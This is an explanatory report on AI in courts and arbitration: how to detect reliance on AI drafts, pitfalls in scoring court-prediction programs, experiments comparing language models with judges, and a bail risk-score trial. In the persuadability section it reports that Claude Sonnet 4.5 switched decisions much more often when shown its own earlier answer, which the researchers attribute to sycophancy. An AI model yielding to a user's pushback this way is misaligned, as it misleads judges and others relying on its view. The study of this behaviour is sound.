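Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance without obvious errors such as invented cases. The final text is unlikely to reveal it. HKU Law's *Prof. John Zhuang Liu* lists a later study by Liu and Huijun Jia whose title describes AI judicial reasoning as "Indistinguishable from Human".

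To distinguish deciding a case from editing a draft, a court or arbitration body would need to keep the human's first decision, the machine's draft, the edits, and the final text for each case. Each comparison between these records measures something different, and the result depends on whether the human or the machine went first.

| Comparison | Shenzhen: judge first | Arbitration: AI first |
|---|---|---|
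| First decision and final outcome | How often judges change their minds after reading the reasons | How often arbitrators abandon their own view |
| Drafted outcome and final outcome | Mostly whether the model followed the judge | Acceptance and overrides |
| Drafted text and final text | How much judges edit | How much arbitrators edit |

The arbitration body has no record of what the arbitrator would have awarded before seeing the AI draft. Suppose the draft awards a builder $60,000 and the arbitrator signs it. The draft changed the result if the arbitrator had settled on $40,000 after reading the documents, but not if the arbitrator had already settled on $60,000. The file looks the same in both cases unless the arbitrator enters a provisional figure before opening the draft. Even then, the log would not show whether the arbitrator was persuaded by the draft's argument or simply deferred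 to it, although the time spent on the draft and the edits to its reasoning would offer some clues.

An arbitrator can also reject the AI's analysis of a key issue before the AI writes the award, and the draft may then adopt the arbitrator's view. Arbitrators could therefore accept close to 100% of draft awards even if they had often overruled the AI one step earlier. To capture those earlier rejections, the log would have to begin with the first issue summary, and the provisional decision would have to come before that summary.

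In Shenzhen, judges already have to enter their first decision into the system before the model can write the reasons. It would be useful to also record what the software had shown them by then, such as a list of key issues or similar judgments. The court could also count how often judges reverse their first decision after reading the generated reasons. A low count could mean that the first decisions were sound or that the drafts had kept judges from raising useful doubts. To tell which, the court would need the same count for judges who write their own reasons.

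Much of this information may already exist. 孟 and 刘 say systems must record the decision process as it happens and log everything an agent does. FaXin already timestamps every action, if Ferrari and colleagues' account is right, and the association stores its case documents on a single platform. The Shenzhen court and the association could publish how often the outcome changed from the draft, separately from how much of the text changed, without identifying any party.

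## Programs that predict court decisions and how their success is scored

Developers can score a prediction program without involving a judge, whereas a drafting tool needs a judge to accept or reject its output. They give the program information about a case and compare its predicted outcome with the court's decision. A match counts as a hit even when the court made a legal mistake, because the court's own decision is the reference standard.

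To build such a program, researchers collect past cases and label each one with its outcome, such as "affirmed" or "reversed". They turn each case into a list of features, such as the court it came from, the area of law, or the words in a document. A learning algorithm searches for combinations of features that tended to occur with each outcome. The researchers hold back some cases for testing, because a program can do well on its training cases by memorising them.

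### 70% at the US Supreme Court

In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) tested a program on about 28,000 cases from 1816 to 2015. The program was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, each trained on a different random part of the data. Most features came from a database in which experts had coded each case by issue, lower court and so on. The researchers added others, such as how often each justice had previously voted to reverse. For each annual term, they trained the forest only on earlier terms. It predicted every justice's vote, and if a majority of the predicted votes were to reverse, that counted as a predicted reversal.

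The program's use of the time between oral argument and decision fits this design poorly, because nobody knows that time in full until the decision comes out. Katz and colleagues correctly reply that a forecaster can update this number as the weeks pass. But a lawyer who wants a forecast on the day of the argument doesn't have it yet, so the historical score may overstate the accuracy of that forecast.

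The program predicted 70.2% of case outcomes correctly. The researchers also report that it predicted 71.9% of individual votes correctly, although their breakdown of the votes implies about 70%.

How good this score is depends on how well a much simpler rule would do. Over the whole period, the Court declined to reverse in about 60% of cases, so always predicting "not reversed" would be right about 60% of the time. In the last 35 terms of the study, always predicting "reversed" would have been right 63% of the time. A rule that predicts whichever outcome was more common over the previous ten terms is right 67.5% of the time over the whole period. The random forest beats this rule by 2.7 points, or roughly 760 cases in two centuries.

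Katz and colleagues chose the ten-term window because it worked best on the same historical data, which gives the simple rule an advantage over the program. The program's lead was larger over the last century, at nearly five points. But its performance against the simple rules declined under Chief Justice Roberts, who took office in 2005, and that period is the most relevant to anyone who wants to use the program now.

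The program correctly predicted 83% of the cases in which the Court did not reverse, but only 50% of the reversals.

### What 85% accuracy can hide

Suppose a court decides 1,000 appeals, of which 850 fail and 150 succeed. One program outputs "dismissed" every time. Another uses the appeal papers and correctly predicts 80% of the failed appeals and 80% of the successful ones.

| | Always "dismissed" | Uses the appeal papers |
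|---|---|---|
| Failed appeals predicted correctly | 850 of 850 | 680 of 850 |
| Successful appeals predicted correctly | 0 of 150 | 120 of 150 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |

The program that does not use the papers has the higher accuracy, although it never correctly predicts a successful appeal. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by calculating the share of correct predictions separately for the cases with each outcome, then averaging the shares. With two outcomes, a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%, even if the court nearly always decides the same way. On this measure, the Supreme Court program scores about 67%, compared with 64% for the ten-term rule.

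Balanced accuracy also doesn't measure how often a prediction of success is correct, which matters to a litigant deciding whether to appeal. The program that uses the papers predicts success in 290 appeals, of which 120 succeed and 170 fail, so its predictions of success are correct only 41% of the time.

Probabilities are more useful here than yes-or-no answers. A program is *calibrated* if outcomes it gives a 41% chance happen about 41% of the time. The program in the example would be calibrated if it gave a 41% chance of success to the 290 appeals it flags and 4% to the other 710, of which 30 succeed. If it gave the flagged appeals 90%, it would separate them from the rest just as well but be badly overconfident. Calibration isn't enough on its own, since a program that gives every appeal a 15% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish strong appeals from weak ones.

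Even with calibrated probabilities, no appeal in the example has a better than even chance of succeeding. The most accurate yes-or-no answer is therefore "dismissed" in every case, and a developer who cared only about accuracy would end up with the program that ignores the papers.

Published scores often aren't compared with the score from always guessing the same outcome. The 96% reported for Prometea in Buenos Aires is one example. In *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026), seven language models chose among seven possible outcomes for French cases and scored between 30% and 41%, while always picking the most common outcome would have scored 32%. Claude Sonnet 5 did somewhat better than those seven on a measure that corrects for chance. Ovcharov recommends that every test built from court registries report the score a simple rule can reach without a model.

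### 79% at the European Court of Human Rights

Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used the text of judgments instead of coded features. Their 584 judgments concerned three articles of the European Convention, which cover torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The program counted words and short phrases, grouped related ones into topics, and learned which were associated with a violation. The researchers trained it on 90% of the cases and tested it on the other 10%, repeating this ten times so that each case was tested once.

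The best version scored 79%, the average of its scores of 75%, 84% and 78% on the three articles. If each case counts equally, the figure is closer to 77.5%, because the highest score came from the smallest group, 80 fair-trial cases. The researchers chose equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so always guessing the same outcome scores 50%. A lead of nearly 30 points over that baseline looks far more impressive than a lead of 2.7 points.

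However, the program worked from text that the court wrote after reaching its decision. Aletras and colleagues had no access to the applications and briefs, so they used published judgments instead, and they acknowledge that the court may word the facts to fit its conclusion. They give some reasons to think the problem is limited: the Strasbourg court usually takes the facts from national courts, has to present them neutrally, and describes events that the parties seldom dispute.

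*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications of the European Court* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) describes another, more basic problem: the text still included arguments by the court that referred to the outcome, which made the score too high. A later study that corrected this averaged 75% across nine articles.

The 584 cases were also unusual because they had reached judgment. In 2015 the court rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications at an earlier stage and delivered 891 judgments on the merits. For most applicants, the outcome depends on that earlier decision, which the program was not designed to predict.

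### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

"Prediction" in this field covers three different tasks, which Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023) separate in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*:

- **Outcome identification** means finding a verdict that the text states, such as a sentence announcing a violation. This is useful for compiling statistics.
- **Outcome-based categorisation** means sorting decided cases by result, using other parts of the published judgment, such as the facts.
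- **Outcome forecasting** means predicting a decision from material that existed before the court made it.

Only forecasting helps someone who does not yet know the result. The Strasbourg study is categorisation, while the Supreme Court study is forecasting, although there is some doubt about its timing. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers that claim to predict court decisions and found that only 12 (about 7%) used suitable data. Those 12 reported scores between 56% and 79%, while many of the others reported more than 90%.

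The gap exists because a court's decision partly shapes its statement of facts. At the start of a case, two parties give competing accounts. By the end, the judge has chosen which witnesses to believe, dropped events that turned out legally irrelevant, and described the rest in a way that supports the result. A program can pick up on these choices even if no sentence states the verdict. This is called *leakage*, because the text given to the program contains information about the outcome it is supposed to predict.

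Medvedeva and colleagues tested the same kinds of program on two descriptions of the same European Court of Human Rights cases: the facts section of the final judgment, and the summary the court sends to the government concerned, often years before it rules. For 540 cases decided in 2019, the best program scored 92% with the judgment's facts and 65% with the earlier summary. Always guessing "violation" would have scored 58%.

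Leakage may not explain all of the 27-point drop. The early summary mostly gives the applicant's side, so it also leaves out legitimate information that the judges later had. The researchers ruled out the greater length of the judgment's facts as an explanation, because shortening them to match the summaries did not consistently lower the score of the program they tested.

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, by Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), reports more hopeful results. They trained programs on short summaries of some 33,000 claims from British employment tribunals and listed 200 phrases that might reveal the outcome, such as "claimant failed to". They scored the programs with macro-F1, which combines the share of a program's predictions of an outcome that are right with the share of actual cases of that outcome that it finds, and gives each outcome equal weight.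 The full program scored 62.3 out of 100. A program that used only the 200 phrases scored 56, more than legal experts, who scored roughly 51 with the same summaries. But when the researchers removed the phrases and retrained the full program, it still scored 61.6.

They conclude that useful information remains after the phrases that reveal the outcome are removed. This is plausible, but the list of phrases was rough. A language model compiled it, and on a sample of 30 phrases its classification matched a law professor's only 53% of the time. The list probably missed some phrases that reveal the outcome and included some harmless ones. For example, it contained "unauthorised deduction from", which may just describe the type of claim.

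Scores also fall when a program trained on past years has to predict later ones, as judges reinterpret the law and new kinds of dispute arise. A random test set hides this drop because the program can learn from a 2015 judgment and then "predict" one from 2010. In earlier Strasbourg experiments on three articles, accuracy averaged 77% when training and test cases came from mixed years, and between 58% and 68% when the test cases came later.

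A high score in one year is also weak evidence that a program will do well the next. The program that scored 92% on the facts of 2019 judgments scored 56% on those of 2020, even though it had an extra year of training data. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length of the cases, their vocabulary and the mix of countries, and could not explain the fall. Using the early summaries, the best program for 2020 reached 65% accuracy, slightly worse than the 67% for always guessing "violation". However, its balanced accuracy was about 62%, so it had some ability to distinguish violations from non-violations.

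### Language models that may already contain the answer

Language models have a further problem, called *contamination*. Their training data may include the ruling, or news and commentary about it, so a model may recall the outcome instead of inferring it. Deleting the verdict from the input doesn't prevent this, because the model learned the outcome during training.

Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date does not work reliably. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a US disability-benefits appeal that a court rejected in January 2018. A model asked to forecast the outcome as of two weeks earlier gave the claimant a 0% chance, and all five of its supporting claims described the later decision. A method that blocked later court records produced an estimate of 15%. Both estimates count as correct, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the first relied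 on later information. On average, though, legal cases had less of this leakage than the other kinds of prediction tested, because models could base most answers on older precedents and procedural history.

*TEMPO* (2026) gives another example from a disability case. The model had a cutoff of 4 June 2018 but cited a petition from that October and two rulings against the claimant from the months in between. The claimant had actually won. A model's supposed memory of a case can be wrong, so contamination may lower a score as well as raise it.

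Testing models on questions resolved before their training data ended seems more often to raise the score. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of general forecasting questions, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on these questions than on later ones, though some of the difference may be because the earlier questions were easier.

One of several remedies researchers have tried is to disguise the cases. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) asked models to pick the correct legal holding from five options, then replaced the names and citations with invented ones. The scores of models built for such decisions fell by only 0.5 to 2.2 points. Given the citation alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right holding 74% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. So models can recognise many American cases, but at least the specialised ones didn't depend on doing so. As the paper points out,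 a test like this cannot show whether a model saw a case in training.

Another remedy is to use recent cases. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used 30 recent Strasbourg judgments on freedom of expression after early experiments showed that models had memorised well-known ones. This reduces contamination but not leakage, because the facts still come from the finished judgment.

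The cleanest test uses cases the court has not yet decided. Medvedeva and McBride recommend collecting pending cases, recording the predictions and waiting for the rulings. Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*, run with *The Economist*, did roughly this by inviting people to compete with language models at predicting pending Supreme Court cases.

In *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025. All four models came out before the term started, so their original training could not have included the decisions, but such a test must also stop models from looking up results online. The models predicted some aspects of the decisions surprisingly well, but Stillwell and Harrington found that conventional measures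 overstated their performance.

The highest recent score for the Supreme Court comes from Stiglitz (2026), who further trained a language model on fifteen years of material about the Court. On the term that began in October 2024, it predicted 74% of votes and 82% of case outcomes, and beat human crowds on the outcomes. Always predicting a win for the petitioner, the party asking the Court to overturn a ruling, has historically been right at least 66% of the time, according to Legalytics, a newsletter that analyses Supreme Court data. A term has only about 60 argued cases, so the 82% has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. The model probably beats the simple rule, but a narrow lead over human forecasters in one term could be luck. Training on earlier terms also doesn't by itself rule out contamination, because the underlying language model may have learned from later text.

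### Whether a perfect predictor would give good advice

Suppose researchers solve all these problems and build a program that predicts every ruling correctly. If the court in the earlier example was wrong to dismiss 50 of the 850 appeals that failed, the program would predict those 50 dismissals too and score 100%. If it predicts what the judge using it would do anyway, its advice can't improve any decision.

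An imperfect program can change judges' decisions, and its score then no longer measures how well it predicts what they would have decided without it. Suppose judges see the predictions of the program that agrees with unaided judges in 800 of 1,000 appeals, and defer to it in half of the 200 cases where they would have disagreed. Its hit rate rises from 80% to 90%, although the program has not improved. Of the 30 successful appeals it used to miss, 15 now fail. The court records these as dismissals, and the developer counts them as correct predictions and trains the next version on them.

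Once the judge sees the program's output before deciding, the hit rate becomes an acceptance rate. It counts both cases in which the judge would have reached the same decision unaided and cases in which the judge deferred to the program. To find out how well the program still predicts, the developer would have to score it on cases the judge decided without seeing its output.

Medvedeva and McBride oppose any use of these programs to guide judges' decisions. They worry that judges would lose skills and that the law might stagnate, since a program can learn only from past decisions. Judges sometimes depart from precedent, as they did in an experiment that Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with a language model in *Judge AI*. A program trained on earlier cases would treat each departure as an anomaly.

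The main reply is that predictability and consistency are legal values too. People need to know roughly how a court will treat them, and it is unfair if the result depends on which judge they get. In the Strasbourg experiments, a program that used only the judges' surnames predicted 65% of outcomes correctly, on data where guessing scores 50%. This may be partly because some judges sit on particular kinds of case, but the result suggests why a judge might want to know how colleagues usually decide. For this purpose, the program should predict the court's general practice rather than the individual judge's decisions.

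Bex and Prakken (2021), in *Can predictive justice improve the predictability and consistency of judicial decision-making?*, accept part of this argument. They think that prediction programs might minimise errors in the long run, but only after major technical advances and only if lawyers come to value a low overall error rate above justice in the particular case. They also argue that any useful information a judge gets from a program about an individual case would come from its explanation, not its prediction. For example, a judge who learns that 96% of similar appeals fail still has to find out whether this one is an exception.

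The case for consistency is strongest where the law is stable and judges differ for no legal reason. It is much weaker after a higher court changes the rule. The program will then keep predicting the old result until there are enough new decisions to retrain it, and those decisions will come slowly if judges follow its predictions.

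## One war-crimes appeal decided by judges, students and language models

Real cases rarely show how often judges depart from the law, since no two cases have the same facts. Researchers can measure this by giving many judges the same case and changing one detail at a time.

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave 31 US federal judges an appeal in a war-crimes case, and each judge spent about 55 minutes on it. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same appeal to 91 students at elite American law schools, and Posner and Saran gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

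### Two defendants and two precedents

The appeal closely resembled that of Momčilo Perišić, chief of the general staff of the Yugoslav army, who supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians. An international tribunal convicted him in 2011 of aiding and abetting their crimes, and its appeals chamber overturned the conviction in 2013. The legal question was whether someone aids and abets a crime only if their help is "specifically directed" at it.

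Spamann and Klöhn replaced Perišić with one of two invented defendants. Ante Horvat deeply regretted the violence and became vice-chairman of a reconciliation commission after the war, while Borislav Vuković publicly ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. Each judge also received one of two real decisions by the appeals chamber. One held that the crime does not require specific direction, which favours affirming the conviction, and the other held that it does, which favours reversal. This made four versions of the case, and each judge decided only one.

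The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but their rates of affirming the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percentage points. (The gap is about 37 points in the data that Posner and Saran use, where three decisions that contradicted the judge's own reasons were corrected.) Surveyed law professors had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons did not mention the defendant's character, so an expert who audited those reasons would have missed what seems to have influenced the decisions most.

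Spamann and Klöhn (2024) report in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* that the precedent strongly affected students' decisions and the defendant's character did not, the opposite of the result for judges.

### What GPT-4o decided

GPT-4o could process about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and the trial judgment alone was about 229,000, so Posner and Saran had the model summarise the judgment and the precedent. They supplied the agreed facts, both sides' briefs and the tribunal's statute in full. They ran each of the four versions 25 times, with moderate randomness, and asked for a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

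The share of decisions that affirmed the conviction can be worked out from the differences and regression results in their paper:

| Defendant | Precedent favours | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | affirming | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Sympathetic | reversing | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | affirming | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Unsympathetic | reversing | 88% | 61% | 72% |

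Like the students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and showed no significant response to the defendant's character. It differed most from the judges in the first row, where the law favoured conviction and sympathy favoured acquittal. There, GPT-4o affirmed every time, 60 percentage points more often than the judges.

That gap is based on very few judges. The published rates imply about ten in the first row, four of whom affirmed. An exact 95% interval for four out of ten runs from 12% to 74%, so the true gap could be anywhere from 26 to 88 points. Chance may also explain why judges affirmed Horvat's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversing it. But the weak influence of precedent is probably not due to chance. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) used a similar appeal with 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent.

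GPT-4o also did not follow precedent consistently. It affirmed in 76% of runs even when the precedent favoured reversal. Posner and Saran suspect that the model is biased towards affirming, perhaps because most real appeals fail and its training data reflect that.

Running the model 100 times is closer to asking one person the same question many times than to asking 100 judges, so the significance tests describe how consistently this model behaves, not how a population of AI judges would behave. The model was not especially consistent. When Posner and Saran later repeated the experiment with the same random seeds, which should reproduce the same output, 24 of the 100 decisions changed.

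Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, with little success. They asked it how many of 25 judges would affirm, and it answered 17 or 18 in every version. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned Horvat's reconciliation work but dismissed it. It still affirmed his conviction when told to decide as a legal realist, and gave policy reasons. The defendant's character made a difference only when the prompt cast the model as a legal scholar reviewing the trial court. Posner and Saran count this as a step towards the judges, but by their own description the model was more likely to approve the sympathetic man's conviction, which is the opposite of what the judges did.

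### One set of decisions, two scores

Whether GPT-4o did well depends on the reference standard. The next table scores the same decisions in two ways, giving the four versions of the case equal weight. The first score is the chance that a decision matches that of a randomly chosen judge who had the same version. The second is the share of decisions that followed the precedent. The last two rows show imaginary programs for comparison.

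| | Matches a judge | Follows the precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 72% (another judge) | 42% |
| Students | 62% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 61% |
| Always affirms | 78% | 50% |
| Always follows the precedent | 42% | 100% |

GPT-4o scores 19 points higher than the judges on fidelity to precedent, but it agrees with them less often than a program that affirms every conviction would. The judges agree with one another only 72% of the time, so agreement with them is a weak measure of quality.

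Scoring models by their agreement with judges can favor a model that follows precedent less closely. GPT-4o's affirmance rates differed from the judges' by 21 percentage points on average. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer Google model that could read the full documents, differed by about 59 points. A program that always followed the precedent would differ by about 58, so Gemini 3 Pro seems to have followed it nearly every time.

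Posner and Saran ran fourteen further tests on other models and settings, and twelve gave results closer to the students' than to the judges'. Both exceptions used GPT-4.1. At one setting it came within 7 points of the judges on average, but at the other it tended to decide against the precedent, so its resemblance to the judges is hardly evidence of skill.

A few of the newer models did respond to the defendant's character, though not always in the same direction. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the cues about character because the summaries left them out. This is doubtful, because they report that the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

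### A car accident with a clearer rule

A war-crimes appeal is unusual work for an American judge, so Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, also repeated an experiment that used a more ordinary case. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given that case to 61 federal judges. In the case, a passenger is severely injured in a car accident, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judge must decide whether to apply Nebraska law, which would give her the full amount, or Kansas law, which caps the award at $250,000.

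Some judges sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule requires applying the law of the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied where the accident happened and which party was more sympathetic.

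The judges followed the law, as the experiment defined it, in 52% of cases. GPT-5 did so in all 200 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro also did so every time. Older models ranged from 92% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 50% (GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout), with GPT-4o at 90%. GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the state where the two people lived, which was right in South Dakota and wrong in Wyoming. Posner and Saran checked for contamination and found no sign that GPT-5 recognised the experiment.

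Part of the gap between GPT-5's perfect score and the judges' 52% depends on how one reads South Dakota's standard. Posner and Saran think that it allows a judge to choose the place of the accident, for example if most of the medical treatment happened there. That choice would then be a different use of judgment, not a mistake. In Wyoming, where the rule leaves much less room for discretion, the judges scored roughly 77% if the four Wyoming versions count equally. GPT-5 still did better there, but its lead was about half as large.

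The judges showed no sympathy effect this time, but they seemed to dislike the cap. They applied it in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. The description of the passenger's injuries is gruesome, and some judges may have thought it unjust to leave most of them uncompensated.

### Were the judges wrong?

Legal scholars have argued for about a century over how to regard departures like these. *Formalists* hold that judges should apply the rules and precedents and leave changes in the law to others. On this view, the judges in both experiments made errors and the best models did not. Formalists argue that people can plan around a rule only if courts apply it, and that two defendants who did the same thing should get the same verdict even if one is more likeable. Their case is stronger because the judges did not mention this influence in their reasons, so a losing party could not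 appeal against it.

*Legal realists* reply that rules are incomplete and sometimes lead to bad results, and that judges have always softened them. This lets the law adapt and helps the public accept it. The car accident is the realists' best example. In 2019, after the judges had taken part, the Supreme Court of Kansas struck down the state's cap as unconstitutional. A judge who avoided the cap in 2018 did not follow the law as it stood, but was not obviously a bad judge.

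The war-crimes appeal is weaker evidence for the realists. Regret after a war might affect how long the sentence should be, but it is hard to see why it should affect whether an earlier act was a crime. Posner and Saran mention that remorse might suggest the man never had a guilty state of mind. That would make his character legally relevant, although none of the judges gave this reason.

The formalist scoring has its own weakness in this case because the precedent was persuasive, not binding. A judge could lawfully read the statute, decide that the earlier ruling was mistaken, and depart from it. Most formalists value following precedent, but doing so is not the same as being legally correct. The Wyoming rule is a better test of legal accuracy because it comes much closer to determining the answer.

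Posner leans towards the realists. In a lecture in April 2026, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that the models decide like law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The paper likewise argues that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges than they are. But this doesn't follow, because the experiment tested only a small part of a judge's work. Students may be worse at most of that work, such as running a trial or deciding whom to believe, and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm.

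Posner and Saran propose letting AI, subject to review by human judges, decide low-stakes disputes in which people agree that a court should apply the rules mechanically. In such disputes, how closely a decision follows the rules is a reasonable measure of its accuracy. Where judges have real discretion, a single accuracy figure would hide a choice between two theories of judging.

### When the stronger advocate wins

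Formalists and realists can at least agree that the result should not depend on which side's argument the judge reads first. It also should not depend too much on who wrote the argument, although a hearing would have no purpose if the judge were not open to persuasion.

Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far AI judges meet this standard in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models, acting as advocates, wrote 1,200 short arguments covering both sides of every case. Suttle and Lillis then showed the facts and one argument from each side to 20 AI judges, which were different models or the same model with more or less reasoning. They assigned the advocates to sides at random and ran 24,000 trials.

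Because of the random assignment, an AI judge that ignored the arguments would side with each advocate about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure persuadability as the distance from that half. If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the trials, the score is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

which is 0 when they win equally often and 0.5 when one always wins. Every AI judge scored significantly above zero. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the AI judge. When the strongest advocate, GPT-5.1, met the weakest, GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90%.

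This limits accuracy under any reference standard, provided that the right answer does not depend on who argues the case. Suppose that an AI judge hears 100 cases twice, with the advocates swapping sides, and the stronger advocate wins 180 of the 200 hearings (90%). In at least 80 cases, the stronger advocate must have won both hearings, for opposite parties, so one of the two results is wrong. That makes at least 80 errors in 200 hearings, so accuracy is at most 60%. If the stronger advocate wins 63% of hearings, accuracy is at most 87%.

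Sensitivity to the order of the arguments similarly limits an AI judge's accuracy. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides in the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o. The winner changed in 11% of trials for the AI judge least affected by the order and 58% for the one most affected. If a share *f* of results changes, average accuracy over both orders cannot exceed 1 − *f*/2, which is 94% for the first judge and 71% for the second.

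For the best models, some of these changes may be random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed its decision in 11% of trials, gave its usual answer about 90% of the time when it saw the same facts repeatedly without any arguments. At that rate, two runs could disagree in up to 18% of cases even with nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time but changed its decision in 16–18% of trials when the order changed, so order probably did affect its decisions. It makes little difference to the losing party whether randomness or order caused the change, and the maximum possible accuracy is the same either way.

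A model can score low on persuadability because it cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones. This was apparently the case for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which had the lowest average score but changed 58% of its results with the order. In a further test that supports this explanation, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide without arguments, then showed it only an argument for the other side. GPT-5-nano switched in 82% of trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7–11%.

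In that test Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11–18% of trials when it saw only the facts and the argument, but in 55–66% when the prompt also included its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. If a judge asks a chatbot for a view and then objects to it, the chatbot's agreement may therefore be weak evidence that the objection is right.

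It is less clear how much of this persuasion is undesirable. A better advocate may win by raising a good legal point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this, since advocates that had seen the arguments from the real case did slightly better than the same models without them. But two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on the better one in only 100. Neither graduate ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently did, so the AI judges seem to respond partly to features that the graduates did not value.

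The experiment also has no human comparison. Suttle (2026) acknowledges in *Judge Dread?*, an article for Irish lawyers, that nobody knows whether human judges are more or less persuadable in the same cases. Good advocates presumably win more often before human judges too. He worries that AI could widen the advantage of parties who can pay for the best advocate, whether human or machine. The hard cases in this experiment probably also exaggerate the effect, since a clear rule like Wyoming's leaves an advocate less room to argue.

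## The Dane County trial of bail decisions with and without a risk score

Prometea's 33 approvals would be more informative if the same court had also decided similar cases without seeing the program's drafts. Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial that allows this comparison for bail decisions. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the county calculated a risk score for eligible arrestees and decided essentially at random whether the people at the bail hearing would see it. Comparing the two groups shows how much the score changed decisions and, with some algebra, whether it made them more accurate.

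The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the trial with the county. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) develops a method for measuring the change in accuracy and applies it to interim data from around 40% of the trial's cases.

### A short hearing and a printed score

People still in custody after an arrest in Dane County appear before a court commissioner, a judicial officer who decides on bail. The lab's interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), describes hearings of three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 arrestees on a typical afternoon. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer each speak, and the commissioner then chooses between two kinds of bond. With a signature bond, arrestees pay nothing up front and may owe money later only if they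 miss court or break another condition. With cash bail, they must deposit the money before leaving jail.

The choice between cash bail and a signature bond does not fully determine whether an arrestee is released. Some arrestees pay the cash and go home, while others receive a signature bond but stay in jail because, for example, immigration authorities want them held.

The risk score is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It uses nine factors. Age is the only demographic one, and the others concern the current charge and criminal history. The PSA gives each arrestee two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. The researchers tracked the same three outcomes. In the interim data, 18% of arrestees missed a court date, 25% had a new arrest and 5% had a new violent arrest.

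The PSA produces only scores. A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, combines them with local policy, state law and the county's resources to recommend a signature bond or cash bail, along with a level of supervision. Another county could therefore turn the same scores into a different recommendation.

### A 75.5% acceptance rate with a 5.6-point effect

The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The counts below come from the preprint of the same title by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024).

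| | Recommendation not shown | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail recommended and set | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail recommended, signature bond given | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond recommended and given | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decisions that match the recommendation | 659 (69.9%) | 716 (75.5%) |

Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they saw it and in 69.9% when they did not. The net effect of showing it was 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 9.7 points. A court without a comparison group would have only the right-hand column, and could report that its commissioners accepted 75.5% of recommendations.

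The printout increased agreement more for cash bail recommendations (from 43.3% to 51.6%) than for signature bond recommendations (from 85.1% to 88.6%). Yet commissioners gave 705 signature bonds in each group. The printout seems to have changed who received cash bail but left the number of recipients almost the same.

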